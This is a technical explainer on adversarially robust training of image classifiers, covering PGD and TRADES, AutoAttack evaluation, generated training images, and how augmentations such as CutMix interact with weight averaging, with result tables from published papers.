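# Data augmentation alongside generated images in adversarially robust training

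## Background: adversarial training with generated images

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Neural networks do this well on ordinary pictures, but a deliberate change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Adversarial training, the most widely used defence, trains the classifier on images perturbed, within a set limit, to make it err. Since 2021, the strongest methods on small-image benchmarks have added images from a generative model to the training set, often a million and sometimes a hundred million. These methods also use data augmentation, an older technique from ordinary training that randomly edits the training images (for example, by cropping them, mirroring them, or pasting a patch of one onto another) so that the network rarely sees exactly the same picture twice.

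Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers. The classifiers are mostly wide residual networks in two sizes, WRN-28-10 with 36 million parameters and WRN-70-16 with 267 million.

### Threat models and the adversarial objective

A threat model defines what the attacker may do. In this literature, the attacker adds to the image x a perturbation δ whose norm may not exceed a limit ε. Two threat models dominate on CIFAR-10. Under ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, the attacker may change all 3,072 pixel values at once, each by up to 8 levels on the 0–255 scale. Under ℓ2 with ε = 128/255, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the attacker could change one value by 128 levels or every value by about 2.3. Scores under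 the two threat models are not comparable. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reports that the same WRN-28-10 baseline, trained without generated images, withstood attack on 54.44% of test images in the ℓ∞ setting and 72.56% in the ℓ2 setting.

The training objective comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

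min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, D for the distribution from which images x and their labels y are drawn, and E for the average over that distribution. S is the set of perturbations that the threat model allows. L is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The inner maximisation is an attack that finds the perturbation in S with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

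Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The procedure starts from a random point in S and repeats

δ ← proj_S ( δ + α · sign(∇_δ L(θ, x + δ, y)) )

The gradient ∇_δ L shows which way to move each number in the image to raise the loss. Under ℓ∞, each number moves by the step size α in the direction given by the gradient's sign. Under ℓ2, the step follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length. The projection proj_S pulls δ back inside the limit, which for ℓ∞ means clipping each entry to the range from −ε to ε. After the last step, the optimiser updates the weights on the perturbed image as if it were an ordinary training image. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this update reduces the adversarial loss when the function is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these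 networks, but Mądry and colleagues still observed the loss falling steadily.

Madry and colleagues used 7 attack steps of 2 pixel levels each on CIFAR-10. Their wide network reached 87.3% accuracy on unperturbed images and 45.8% against a 20-step attack. The same architecture trained only on natural images reached 95.2% on unperturbed images. Later work mostly uses 10 steps. Each step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, and Rebuffi and colleagues estimate that 10-step training takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training. This is why so many published comparisons rest on one or two runs per setting.

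### The TRADES loss

Most recipes with generated images replace the plain objective with TRADES. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) derives TRADES by splitting the error under attack into two parts. The first is the ordinary error on unperturbed images. The second, the boundary error, counts images that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary, within ε, for a permitted perturbation to push them across. Reducing one part can increase the other. In the paper's toy example, the inputs are points on a line and the correct label flips every ε. A classifier that follows the labels perfectly makes no ordinary errors but fails on every point under attack, while one that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time with or without an attack.

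The TRADES loss has a term for each part:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ CE(f(x), y) + β · max_(x′) KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) ]

f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, CE is cross-entropy, and x′ ranges over all images within ε of x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the prediction on x′ has drifted from the prediction on x. The coefficient β (written 1/λ in the original) sets the price of that drift. On a small network, raising β from 1 to 5 lifted accuracy under attack from 44.68% to 50.64% and cut accuracy on unperturbed images from 87.01% to 81.72%.

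The second term and its gradient are both zero at x′ = x, so the attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image or it will never move. The second term does not contain the label y, so a wrongly labelled image still gives a usable signal about stability, although the mistake harms the first term.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attack perturbs them within the allowed limit. Measured robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack. A weak attack misses some perturbations that would cause misclassification, so the score comes out too high.

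Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced two such failures in PGD. Its fixed step size often leaves it stuck at a mediocre perturbation, however many steps it takes. Its cross-entropy loss can also go flat. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient rounds to zero and the attack has nothing to follow. Their answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

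- a version of PGD on cross-entropy that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls (100 iterations);
- the same method aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that divides score differences by one another so that rescaling cancels out;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, again for nine target classes;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and may query the network 5,000 times.

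Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. When Croce and Hein ran these attacks on more than 50 published models, robust accuracy was below the published figure in all but a couple of cases, and more than ten percentage points below it for 13 models.

Some papers instead report accuracy under AA+MT, which combines AutoAttack's two PGD variants, run with more restarts, and the MultiTargeted attack. On CIFAR-10 the choice hardly matters. The best WRN-70-16 of Rebuffi and colleagues scores 64.25% under AutoAttack and 64.20% under AA+MT. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, their AA+MT figures are 0.4 to 0.8 points higher than their AutoAttack figures, a gap as large as many of the disputed augmentation effects. Plain PGD gives even higher accuracy, so it is suited to monitoring a training run but not to reporting the final result.

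### Robust overfitting and weight averaging

More epochs rarely hurt in ordinary training, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that they can hurt in adversarial training. In their CIFAR-10 run under ℓ∞, robust accuracy against a 10-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8% just after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They named this robust overfitting. It appeared on every dataset they tried, with a loss of 2.7 points under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and 22.8 points under ℓ∞ on ImageNet. Smoother learning-rate schedules and different network sizes did not remove it. They recommended early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. With early stopping alone, plain PGD training matched the published TRADES result, so a good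 part of the apparent progress from new loss functions was due to when training stopped.

Weight averaging is the other common aid. Alongside the weights θ that the optimiser updates, the training program keeps a second copy θ′ and after each step sets

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1−τ)θ

At test time, the model uses the averaged weights θ′. The decay rate τ determines how far back the average reaches. The weights from k steps ago have a share of (1−τ)τᵏ in θ′, so their influence fades geometrically. About 63% of the total share comes from the most recent 1/(1−τ) steps, which is 1,000 steps for τ = 0.999 and 200 for τ = 0.995.

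Rebuffi and colleagues averaged weights with a decay rate of 0.999 and a batch size of 512 when training without added images, and with 0.995 and 1,024 when training with them. The average therefore spans about ten passes over 50,000 images in the first setting and four in the second. Once the individual weights deteriorate, the average does too after a delay, so averaging does not cure robust overfitting. Augmentation can help by keeping successive weights good enough to be worth averaging.

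### Adding generated images

The more direct response to overfitting is more data. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, set out how to get it without collecting any new photographs. With small variations, later work follows the same steps:

1. Train a diffusion model on the classifier's own training set. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it produces new ones by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up step by step. The main studies use DDPM, from 2020, or EDM, from 2022.
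2. Sample images from it and store them before the classifier's training begins. For CIFAR-10 the usual number is 5 million.
3. Give each image a label. DDPM was used without class information, so a separate classifier, trained in the ordinary way and 95.68% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set, supplies the labels. It also scores the images, and only the 100,000 highest-scoring ones per class survive, which leaves 1 million. A class-conditional model such as EDM receives the class as an input, and the label is simply the class requested.
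4. Fill every training batch with a fixed share of real and generated images, and attack both kinds in the same way. A common share is 0.3 real to 0.7 generated, or about 307 real images in a batch of 1,024.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept almost all of this setup but replaced DDPM with EDM. With 1 million images, batches of 1,024 and 800 epochs, WRN-28-10 reached 63.96% robust accuracy, against 60.73% for Rebuffi and colleagues. Better images explain most of that gap but probably not all of it. In shorter runs, class-conditional generation scored 0.9 points higher than unconditional generation, and softening the training labels slightly added another 0.5.

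The generative models are trained only on the classifier's own training set, with one exception. For TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the best results of both Gowal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use a diffusion model trained on all of ImageNet. Wang and colleagues reached 23.40% robust accuracy with EDM trained on TinyImageNet alone and 31.30% with the ImageNet model, and much of that gain comes from the outside data.

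In these papers, an epoch is 50,000 images, however many were generated. It ordinarily means one pass over the whole training set, which would make an epoch with a million extra images 21 times as long. At a real share of 0.3, one epoch contains 15,000 real images and 35,000 generated ones, and it takes the same computation as an epoch without generated images at the same batch size. But each real image appears less often. Over 400 epochs with 1 million generated images, each real image appears about 120 times instead of 400, and each generated image about 14 times. In the 1,600-epoch run of Wang and colleagues, with 50 million generated images and a real share of 0.2, each generated image appears 1.3 times on average. Random cropping or patch pasting can therefore do little to reduce repetition in that run, except among the real images, which still appear about 320 times each.

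The same paper reports how robust overfitting changes as the number of generated images grows, using a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs under ℓ∞. The middle column gives AutoAttack accuracy at the checkpoint selected by early stopping, and the last column gives it at the end of training.

| Generated images | Selected checkpoint | Final epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
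| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |

By 500,000 images, the decline is gone and early stopping no longer makes a difference. This matters for augmentation because its main purpose is to reduce overfitting. Both methods give the network images it has not seen, augmentation by editing existing images and generation by producing new ones. Gowal and colleagues suspected that edited images are too similar to their originals to add much to the training set. If so, generation would be the stronger method, but augmentation could still be useful alongside it.

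Experiments have given mixed results on whether data augmentation still helps when a training recipe includes generated images. Rebuffi and colleagues added CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image onto another and mixes their labels, to a recipe with 1 million DDPM images. Robust accuracy rose from 63.58% to 64.20% on WRN-70-16 and stayed at 60.73% on WRN-28-10. Wang and colleagues tried five augmentations with 1 million EDM images on WRN-28-10, and none beat the default of padding, cropping and flipping.

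## Applying an augmentation inside the training step

Wang and colleagues suggest that such conflicting results may depend on implementation. Papers use the same name for different sequences of operations, and can apply the same operation at different points in the training step. The descriptions below assume CIFAR images of 32 by 32 pixels. A label is a list of class probabilities, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest until an augmentation mixes it with another label.

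### Cropping, flipping and blanking

Pad-and-crop with flips adds 4 black pixels to each side of the image, making it 40 by 40, then cuts out a random 32 by 32 square and mirrors it half the time. The square can sit at 9 horizontal and 9 vertical positions, so each image has 81 possible crops, or 162 counting mirrored versions. A crop loses about 13% of the original picture on average and at most about 23%. The label stays the same. Most other augmentations are applied after this one. In *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (Li and Spratling, 2023), for example, "CutMix" means flip, pad-and-crop and then CutMix.

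Cutout blanks a square window of the image and leaves the label unchanged. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) use a window 16 pixels wide, filled with the dataset's average colour, in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, which revises part of their earlier paper. They pick the window's centre uniformly within the image, so the window can extend past the edge. It lies fully inside only a quarter of the time, and on average it hides about 19% of the image rather than the nominal 25%.

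The best window size depends on the network. Rebuffi and colleagues got their best results on WRN-28-10 with a window of about 20 pixels. Li and Spratling also chose 20 pixels for PreActResNet-18, a mid-sized residual network, but chose 8 for WRN-34-1, which is a tenth as wide as the usual WRN-34-10.

### MixUp, CutMix and RICAP

MixUp blends two whole images, x̃ = λx_A + (1−λ)x_B, and blends their labels with the same weights. The weight λ is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and is symmetric around one half. A small α puts most draws close to 0 or 1. Rebuffi and colleagues use α = 0.2, which gives one image at least 90% of the weight in about two thirds of draws. Rice and colleagues had recommended α = 1.4, which makes only about 12% of draws that uneven, so most blends clearly show both images.

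CutMix replaces a rectangle instead of blending. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, give the following procedure for a pair of images A and B:

1. Draw λ from Beta(α, α). With their setting of α = 1, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
2. Draw the centre of a box uniformly within the image, and give the box a width and height of 32√(1−λ) pixels, so that its area is 1−λ of the image.
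3. Clip the box at the image border, and copy the pixels inside it from B to the same place in A.
4. Recompute λ as the share of the image that still comes from A, and set the label to ỹ = λy_A + (1−λ)y_B.

A 16 by 16 patch that lies entirely inside the image covers 256 of 1,024 pixels, so if A is a cat and B a frog, the new label is 0.75 cat and 0.25 frog. If the same box is centred on a corner, only an 8 by 8 patch remains after clipping, and the correct weights are 0.94 and 0.06. An implementation that skips the recomputation in step 4 would still label that image one quarter frog. Clipping also makes CutMix milder. With α = 1, it reduces the average share of the image covered by the box from half to about 32%.

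The pseudo-code of Yun and colleagues leaves out the factor of 32 in step 2, so copying it literally produces patches of about one pixel. It also pairs images by shuffling the batch, and uses one λ and one box for the whole batch. Drawing a new box for each image gives more variety within a batch.

Weighting the labels by area helps, at least in ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, Yun and colleagues measured an error of 16.45% without CutMix and 14.47% with it. The error was 15.17% when both labels got equal weight regardless of area, and 15.89% when only the larger part's label was used. For adversarial training, Li and Spratling tuned α separately for each network and chose 0.25 for PreActResNet-18 and 0.1 for WRN-34-1. At those values, most boxes cover either very little or most of the image, so the network more often gets something close to an ordinary picture.

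RICAP combines four images. It draws each coordinate of a point from a Beta distribution, and the horizontal and vertical lines through that point divide the canvas into four rectangles. Each rectangle receives a random crop of matching size from a different image, and each image's label is weighted by its rectangle's share of the canvas. On a 32×32 canvas, a point at column 24 and row 16 gives weights of 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125. Rebuffi and colleagues use Beta(0.3, 0.3), which makes points near the edges more likely, so one image often fills most of the canvas.

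### AutoAugment, RandAugment and TrivialAugment

Policy augmentations draw from a list of standard image operations, none of which changes the label. Geometric operations rotate, shear or shift the image, and colour operations change its saturation, brightness, contrast or sharpness. More drastic operations include Invert, which produces a negative; Posterize, which reduces the number of colour levels; and Solarize, which inverts only the pixels above a brightness threshold.

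AutoAugment uses a policy found by a reinforcement-learning search for high accuracy in ordinary training. The policy for CIFAR-10 has 25 pairs of operations. For each image, the program picks one pair at random and applies each operation with its own probability and strength. For instance, one pair inverts the image with probability 0.1 and then adjusts the contrast with probability 0.2.

The full AutoAugment recipe flips the image, pads and crops it, applies the policy, and finishes with a 16 by 16 Cutout. Li and Spratling suspect that earlier papers reached opposite conclusions about AutoAugment in adversarial training partly because the name referred only to the policy in some of them. The order of the steps also varies. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli, Jain and Babu, 2022) applies the policy before the crop and flip.

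RandAugment draws N operations at random, rather than following a learned policy, and applies them all at the same strength M. Rebuffi and colleagues drew from 15 operations and tried N from 1 to 3 with M at 1, 3, 5 and 7. They also tested each operation separately and made a second version without Invert, Posterize and Solarize, which had lowered robust accuracy. The scale of M differs between libraries. In the original code, a low M can still posterize heavily, so Rebuffi and colleagues used the timm library's version.

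TrivialAugment has nothing to tune. For each image, it picks one operation uniformly at random from its list and one strength uniformly from that operation's range. Li and Spratling applied it after the flip and crop and added a 16 by 16 Cutout, as in AutoAugment. A user still has to check the ranges, because PyTorch's built-in version, TrivialAugmentWide, rotates by up to 135 degrees and shifts by up to 32 pixels, which can push a CIFAR image completely out of view.

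### IDBH and Cropshift

All of these policies come from ordinary training. Li and Spratling designed IDBH, short for "Improved Diversity and Balanced Hardness", for adversarial training. They call an augmentation hard if it makes images easier to attack. To measure hardness, they take a network trained adversarially without augmentation and divide its robust accuracy on the original test images by its robust accuracy on the augmented ones. Their network's robust accuracy fell from 46.93% on the original images to about 45% when the images were rotated by 3 degrees, and to about 15% at 31 degrees. They wanted as much variety as possible at a moderate hardness that suits the size of the network.

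IDBH runs four layers in a fixed order: flip, Cropshift, one colour or shape operation, and Random Erasing. Cropshift is their replacement for pad-and-crop. At strength N it works as follows:

1. Split N at random into a number of columns and a number of rows to remove.
2. Divide the columns at random between the left and right edges, and the rows between the top and bottom.
3. Place the remaining rectangle at a random position on a black 32 by 32 canvas.

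In pad-and-crop, the part of the image that is removed determines where the rest goes, so an image that loses three columns on the left moves three pixels to the left. Cropshift chooses which rectangle to keep and where to put it separately. If it removes three columns and five rows, there are 24 ways to choose the rectangle and 24 places to put it, which gives 576 results for that split between columns and rows alone. The pseudo-code draws random integers from a range that excludes its upper end, so the range is empty when the split assigns zero columns. Including the upper end fixes this.

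The third layer draws a single operation. In the colour-biased version, saturation, brightness, contrast, sharpness, automatic contrast, histogram equalisation and rotation each have a probability of 1/8, and horizontal and vertical shear each have 1/16. Rotation stays between 1 and 10 degrees in either direction. The shape-biased version instead uses rotation or shear 60% of the time and rotates by up to 30 degrees. Random Erasing then blanks a rectangle whose sides have a ratio between 0.3 and 3.3. The authors searched 80 combinations of settings and published these:

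| Network and dataset | Flip | Cropshift | Colour or shape | Random Erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10, weak | Half the time | Strength 1–10, probability 10/11 | Colour-biased | 2–33% of the image, half the time |
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10, strong | Half the time | Strength 1–10, probability 10/11 | Colour-biased | 2–33% of the image, always |
| WRN-34-1, CIFAR-10 | Half the time | Strength 1–5, probability 5/6 | Colour-biased | Never |
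| PreActResNet-18, SVHN | Never | Strength 1–8, probability 8/9 | Shape-biased | 2–50% of the image, always |

The SVHN settings omit the flip because the dataset consists of photographed house numbers, and a mirrored digit is usually no longer a valid digit. For WRN-34-10, the IDBH paper reuses the PreActResNet-18 settings because there was not enough computing power for a separate search. It gives no settings tuned for WRN-28-10 or WRN-70-16, the networks used in most experiments with generated images, so IDBH results on those networks rely on settings tuned for other networks.

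### Augmenting before the attack

With a batch of 512 and a real share of 0.3, one training step has this order:

1. Load about 154 real and 358 generated images with their labels.
2. Crop and flip each image, then apply the chosen augmentation. This gives an augmented image x̃ and a label ỹ, which differs from the original label only if the augmentation mixes images.
3. Attack x̃, keeping the result x′ within ε of x̃ and within the valid range of pixel values.
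4. Compute the loss from x̃, x′ and ỹ.
5. Update the weights, then update their running average.

The perturbation limit in step 3 applies around the augmented image, not the original, which is why augmentation comes first. If the attack ran first, the augmentation would alter the perturbation. Cutout would erase part of it, and CutMix would join fragments of two perturbations, each computed for a complete image. Multiplying pixel values by 1.9, the upper end of the brightness range in IDBH, would increase a change of 8 levels to about 15 and break the limit. Rebuffi and colleagues tried both orders and found that augmenting first was significantly better, because patching an image after the attack destroys much of the perturbation.

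Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) reported results for both orders in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*. They trained ResNet-20, a very small network, on CIFAR-10 with a 7-step attack and tested it with a 20-step PGD attack under the usual ℓ∞ limit. Without any of the three augmentations, clean accuracy was 74.91% and robust accuracy was 42.13%.

| Augmentation | Clean, augment after attack | Clean, augment before attack | Robust, augment after attack | Robust, augment before attack |
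|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | 73.98% | 62.66% | 39.87% | 40.89% |
| Cutout | 69.72% | 70.10% | 27.61% | 36.49% |
| CutMix | 72.15% | 62.63% | 40.61% | 40.72% |

Augmenting first gave higher robust accuracy in all three cases, though the difference for CutMix is too small to be meaningful. The gap widened to 12.4 points for Cutout, 6.0 for MixUp and 4.2 for CutMix under a second attack, which uses the difference between class scores instead of cross-entropy. Augmenting first also lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points for the two mixing methods. These results support augmenting first, but they are weak evidence on whether the augmentations are worth using in a modern recipe, because the network is tiny, the attacks are weaker than AutoAttack, and Huang and colleagues used neither weight averaging nor generated images.

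A more elaborate design attacks several versions of each image in one step. Addepalli and colleagues make one version with crop and flip alone and two more with AutoAugment followed by crop and flip. They attack each version separately, compute a TRADES loss for each, and average the losses. A further term penalises differences between the network's predictions on the three versions. The network also has two sets of batch-normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals using averages over the batch. One set handles the images that were only cropped and flipped, and the other handles the AutoAugment images. The network uses only the first set at test time, which prevents the unusual colours of AutoAugment from distorting the averages used for ordinary pictures. To limit computation, the attack takes 2 steps instead of 10.

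This was needed because simply switching to AutoAugment had lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 to 2 points. The paper's explanation is that attacks work on pixels, so two pictures of the same object may look alike to a person, but if their pixel values differ greatly, so do the perturbations that fool the network. Training on heavily recoloured images then carries over poorly to the plain images in the test set.

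### Mixed labels in the TRADES loss

With CutMix, the augmented image x̃ enters both terms of the TRADES loss, but the mixed label ỹ enters only the first, the cross-entropy. Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, that term splits into two ordinary losses on the same image:

CE(f(x̃), ỹ) = λ · CE(f(x̃), y_A) + (1−λ) · CE(f(x̃), y_B)

Suppose the network gives the image with a frog patch probabilities of 0.6 for cat and 0.3 for frog. The first term is then 0.75 × 0.51 + 0.25 × 1.20, or about 0.68. Its lowest possible value is about 0.56, reached when the network predicts exactly 0.75 for cat and 0.25 for frog. Because the clean loss cannot fall to zero on mixed images, a higher training loss with CutMix does not necessarily mean that the run is going badly.

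The second term compares two predictions and doesn't use the label, so CutMix affects it only through the image. The network has to keep its prediction stable around a picture that is part cat and part frog, whatever that prediction is. A wrong mixing weight, like any other wrong label, harms only the clean term.

This holds as long as the attack also ignores the label. In the main text of Rebuffi and colleagues, the attack looks for the x′ whose prediction differs most from the prediction on x̃, as in standard TRADES. In a formula in the paper's supplement, the attack instead pushes the prediction away from ỹ. The mixed label would then affect the choice of x′, although the penalty would still compare only the two predictions. Anyone reproducing the CutMix result should decide which attack to use. In plain adversarial training without TRADES, the mixed label enters both the attack and the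 loss, so errors in it have more influence.

### Pairing real and generated images

CutMix, MixUp and RICAP need partners, and with generated images the batch contains two kinds. If the program shuffles the whole batch to find partners, the chance that both images are real is 0.3 × 0.3. For a batch of 512 that gives:

| Pair | Share | Images in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both real | 9% | 46 |
| Both generated | 49% | 251 |
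| One of each | 42% | 215 |

CutMix keeps the average share of real pixels in the batch at 30% but spreads them across more images. The share of images that are entirely real falls from 30% to 9%, while 51% contain at least some real content. At a real share of 0.2, which Wang and colleagues use with more than 1 million generated images, 4% of the images are entirely real, 64% are entirely generated and 32% are mixed.

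Pairing real images with generated ones could help or hurt. It puts real content into new surroundings, and a real image that would otherwise reappear hundreds of times gets a different generated patch each time. But it also joins two sources that may differ slightly in texture, with a visible seam, and the test set contains no such images. Pairing within each pool avoids this seam and leaves 30% of the batch entirely real, but it reduces variety because each real image then has only about 153 possible partners in the batch.

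The way images are paired can change these shares without anyone noticing. The mixing code in timm reverses the batch instead of shuffling it, so the first image is paired with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. If the data loader puts the 154 real images first, each is paired with a generated one. About 60% of the batch is then in mixed pairs (one real and one generated image), 40% is in generated pairs, and none is in real pairs. Shuffling the batch before mixing restores the shares in the table.

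### Choices that papers often leave out

Two runs can both claim "CutMix with 1 million generated images" and still differ in several ways. Where a paper does not settle a point, its released code usually does. Both Wang and colleagues and Rebuffi and colleagues published theirs. The points to check are:

- **Which images the augmentation changes.** It could apply to the real images, the generated ones or both. Real images have the most to gain, since they repeat far more often. If CutMix applies only to them, it changes 30% of the batch instead of all of it. When Wang and colleagues describe their five augmentations, they define each operation but not which pool it applies to.

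- **Whether pairs cross the two pools.** The description of the DDPM runs by Rebuffi and colleagues gives the real share, the batch size of 1,024 and the source of the labels, but no pairing rule.

- **How often the augmentation applies.** Li and Spratling augmented half of the images when they studied hardness and all of them in their main comparison. The CIFAR command published with the original CutMix code applies it to only half of the batches.

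- **What the baseline contains.** Wang and colleagues define their default as padding, cropping and flipping. Rebuffi and colleagues describe theirs as padding and cropping, with no mention of flips.

- **How mixed labels combine with label smoothing.** Wang and colleagues smooth labels by 0.1, which takes 10% of the probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all ten classes. The cat and frog label of 0.75 and 0.25 becomes 0.685 and 0.235, with 0.01 for each of the other eight classes. The result is the same whether the program smooths before or after mixing, provided that it smooths both labels equally. A program that expects a class number instead of a list of probabilities may silently discard the mixture.

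- **How wrong labels spread.** The classifier that labels the DDPM images errs on 4.32% of CIFAR-10 test images. If it erred equally often on the generated images, about 3% of a batch with a real share of 0.3 would carry a wrong label. After random pairing, about 6% of the images would contain a wrong label, but each error would have only part of the weight. The total amount of wrong label stays the same on average. Images from a class-conditional model such as EDM avoid the classifier's mistakes but have their own, whenever the model draws something other than the class requested.

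- **Whether the patch contains what its label says.** CutMix assigns weight by area, so a patch of empty background from the frog picture still adds to the frog label. The opposite problem arises on SVHN, where a picture often shows neighbouring digits besides the one that counts. Rebuffi and colleagues consider CutMix unsuited to that dataset for this reason.

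## Training with augmentation and weight averaging but no generated images

The case for using CutMix alongside generated images rests on experiments that had no generated images. The first attempts, in 2020, failed.

### The negative results of 2020

Rice and colleagues tested whether Cutout, MixUp and penalties on large weights reduce robust overfitting. Cutout and MixUp slowed the late fall in robust accuracy, but at the end of training neither beat the checkpoint that early stopping selects from an ordinary pad-and-crop run. Combining them with early stopping brought no significant gain. Only adding unlabelled images helped, and even then accuracy varied so much between epochs that the improvement appeared only at some checkpoints.

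Two other groups reached the same conclusion that year. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, found that standard augmentations did not improve robustness. According to Li and Spratling, MixUp with early stopping gained less than 0.4 points in these studies, and Cutout gained nothing.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, also saw no benefit from augmentation beyond pad-and-crop, but they were the first to study weight averaging in adversarial training, which augmentation needed in order to help. Weight averaging added 1.41 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than the 1.11 points they gained by switching from plain adversarial training to TRADES. The averaged model also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so early stopping was less likely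 to miss the best checkpoint. With TRADES, weight averaging, a WRN-70-16 and the smooth activation function Swish, they reached 57.20% under AutoAttack, the best result at the time without additional data.

### CutMix with averaged weights

In March 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues overturned the negative conclusion by combining augmentation with weight averaging. In their main experiments they trained with TRADES for 400 epochs, cut the learning rate tenfold two thirds of the way through, and averaged the weights with a decay rate of 0.999. They trained two models per setting, used 1,024 held-out images to choose the checkpoint and the better model, and measured robust accuracy under AA+MT. The table gives their results with pad-and-crop and with CutMix. Rows use the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 unless marked ℓ2.

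| Dataset and network | Robust, pad-and-crop | Robust, CutMix | Change in robust accuracy | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50.52% | 52.28% | +1.76 | −2.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 52.52% | 54.80% | +2.28 | −1.33 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 57.50% | +3.06 | +1.77 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 55.13% | 58.09% | +2.96 | +1.29 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 55.69% | 59.25% | +3.56 | +2.00 |
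| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 57.17% | 60.07% | +2.90 | +1.23 |
| CIFAR-10 (ℓ2), WRN-28-10 | 72.56% | 76.12% | +3.56 | +2.75 |
| CIFAR-10 (ℓ2), WRN-70-16 | 74.50% | 76.66% | +2.16 | +1.53 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 28.75% | 30.50% | +1.75 | +3.92 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 30.62% | 33.24% | +2.62 | +6.11 |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 56.83% | 57.32% | +0.49 | +1.65 |
| TinyImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 21.83% | 23.83% | +2.00 | +0.42 |

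In the first six rows both columns use weight averaging, so the difference comes from CutMix. The ℓ2 baseline for WRN-70-16 is the model that Gowal, Qin and colleagues had published the year before, so that comparison is a little less direct. Sampling error on 10,000 test images is about half a point per score, much less than the gains on the wide networks. The gradient-free Square Attack found no errors in the CutMix models that the other attacks had missed, so the gains do not come from blocking the attack's gradients either.

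On the two ResNets, CutMix raised robust accuracy by less and lowered clean accuracy. ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, may be too small to fit patched images, ordinary images and their perturbed versions together. On SVHN, a dataset poorly suited to CutMix, the gain was close to zero.

Rebuffi and colleagues also compared other augmentations on WRN-28-10. These are the results on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, all with weight averaging:

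| Augmentation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.74% |
| Pad-and-crop | 54.44% |
| RandAugment | 55.46% |
| MixUp | 55.62% |
| AutoAugment | 55.68% |
| RandAugment without Invert, Posterize and Solarize | 56.51% |
| CutMix | 57.50% |
| CutMix with the reduced RandAugment | 58.09% |

AutoAugment and RandAugment improved on pad-and-crop by 1.0 to 1.2 points but fell about 2 points short of CutMix. Their clean accuracy, 86.5% and 86.7%, was slightly higher than CutMix's, so choosing by clean accuracy alone would favor the wrong augmentation. Cutout, RICAP and SmoothMix (a version of CutMix with soft-edged patches) also beat MixUp. The combination in the last row added 0.59 points to CutMix, but it was the best of twelve RandAugment settings, so part of this small gain could be due to chance.

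### Why averaging and augmentation help each other

Rebuffi and colleagues explain the gain by treating weight averaging as a cheap ensemble, that is, a group of models whose predictions are combined. The argument runs as follows:

1. Models that make different mistakes do better together. If one model gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.4, the average of 0.6 is still enough to get the image right.
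2. Averaging the weights of several snapshots from one training run gives roughly the same result as averaging their predictions: f(x; Σwᵢθᵢ) ≈ Σwᵢf(x; θᵢ). The two sides are equal if the network's output is linear in its weights over the region that the snapshots cover.
3. The average improves on its members only if they are about equally accurate and err on different images. A snapshot that is clearly worse than the others drags the average down.
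4. With pad-and-crop, snapshots get worse after the cut in the learning rate because of robust overfitting. With CutMix they keep the same robust accuracy until the end of training, so each one is worth including.

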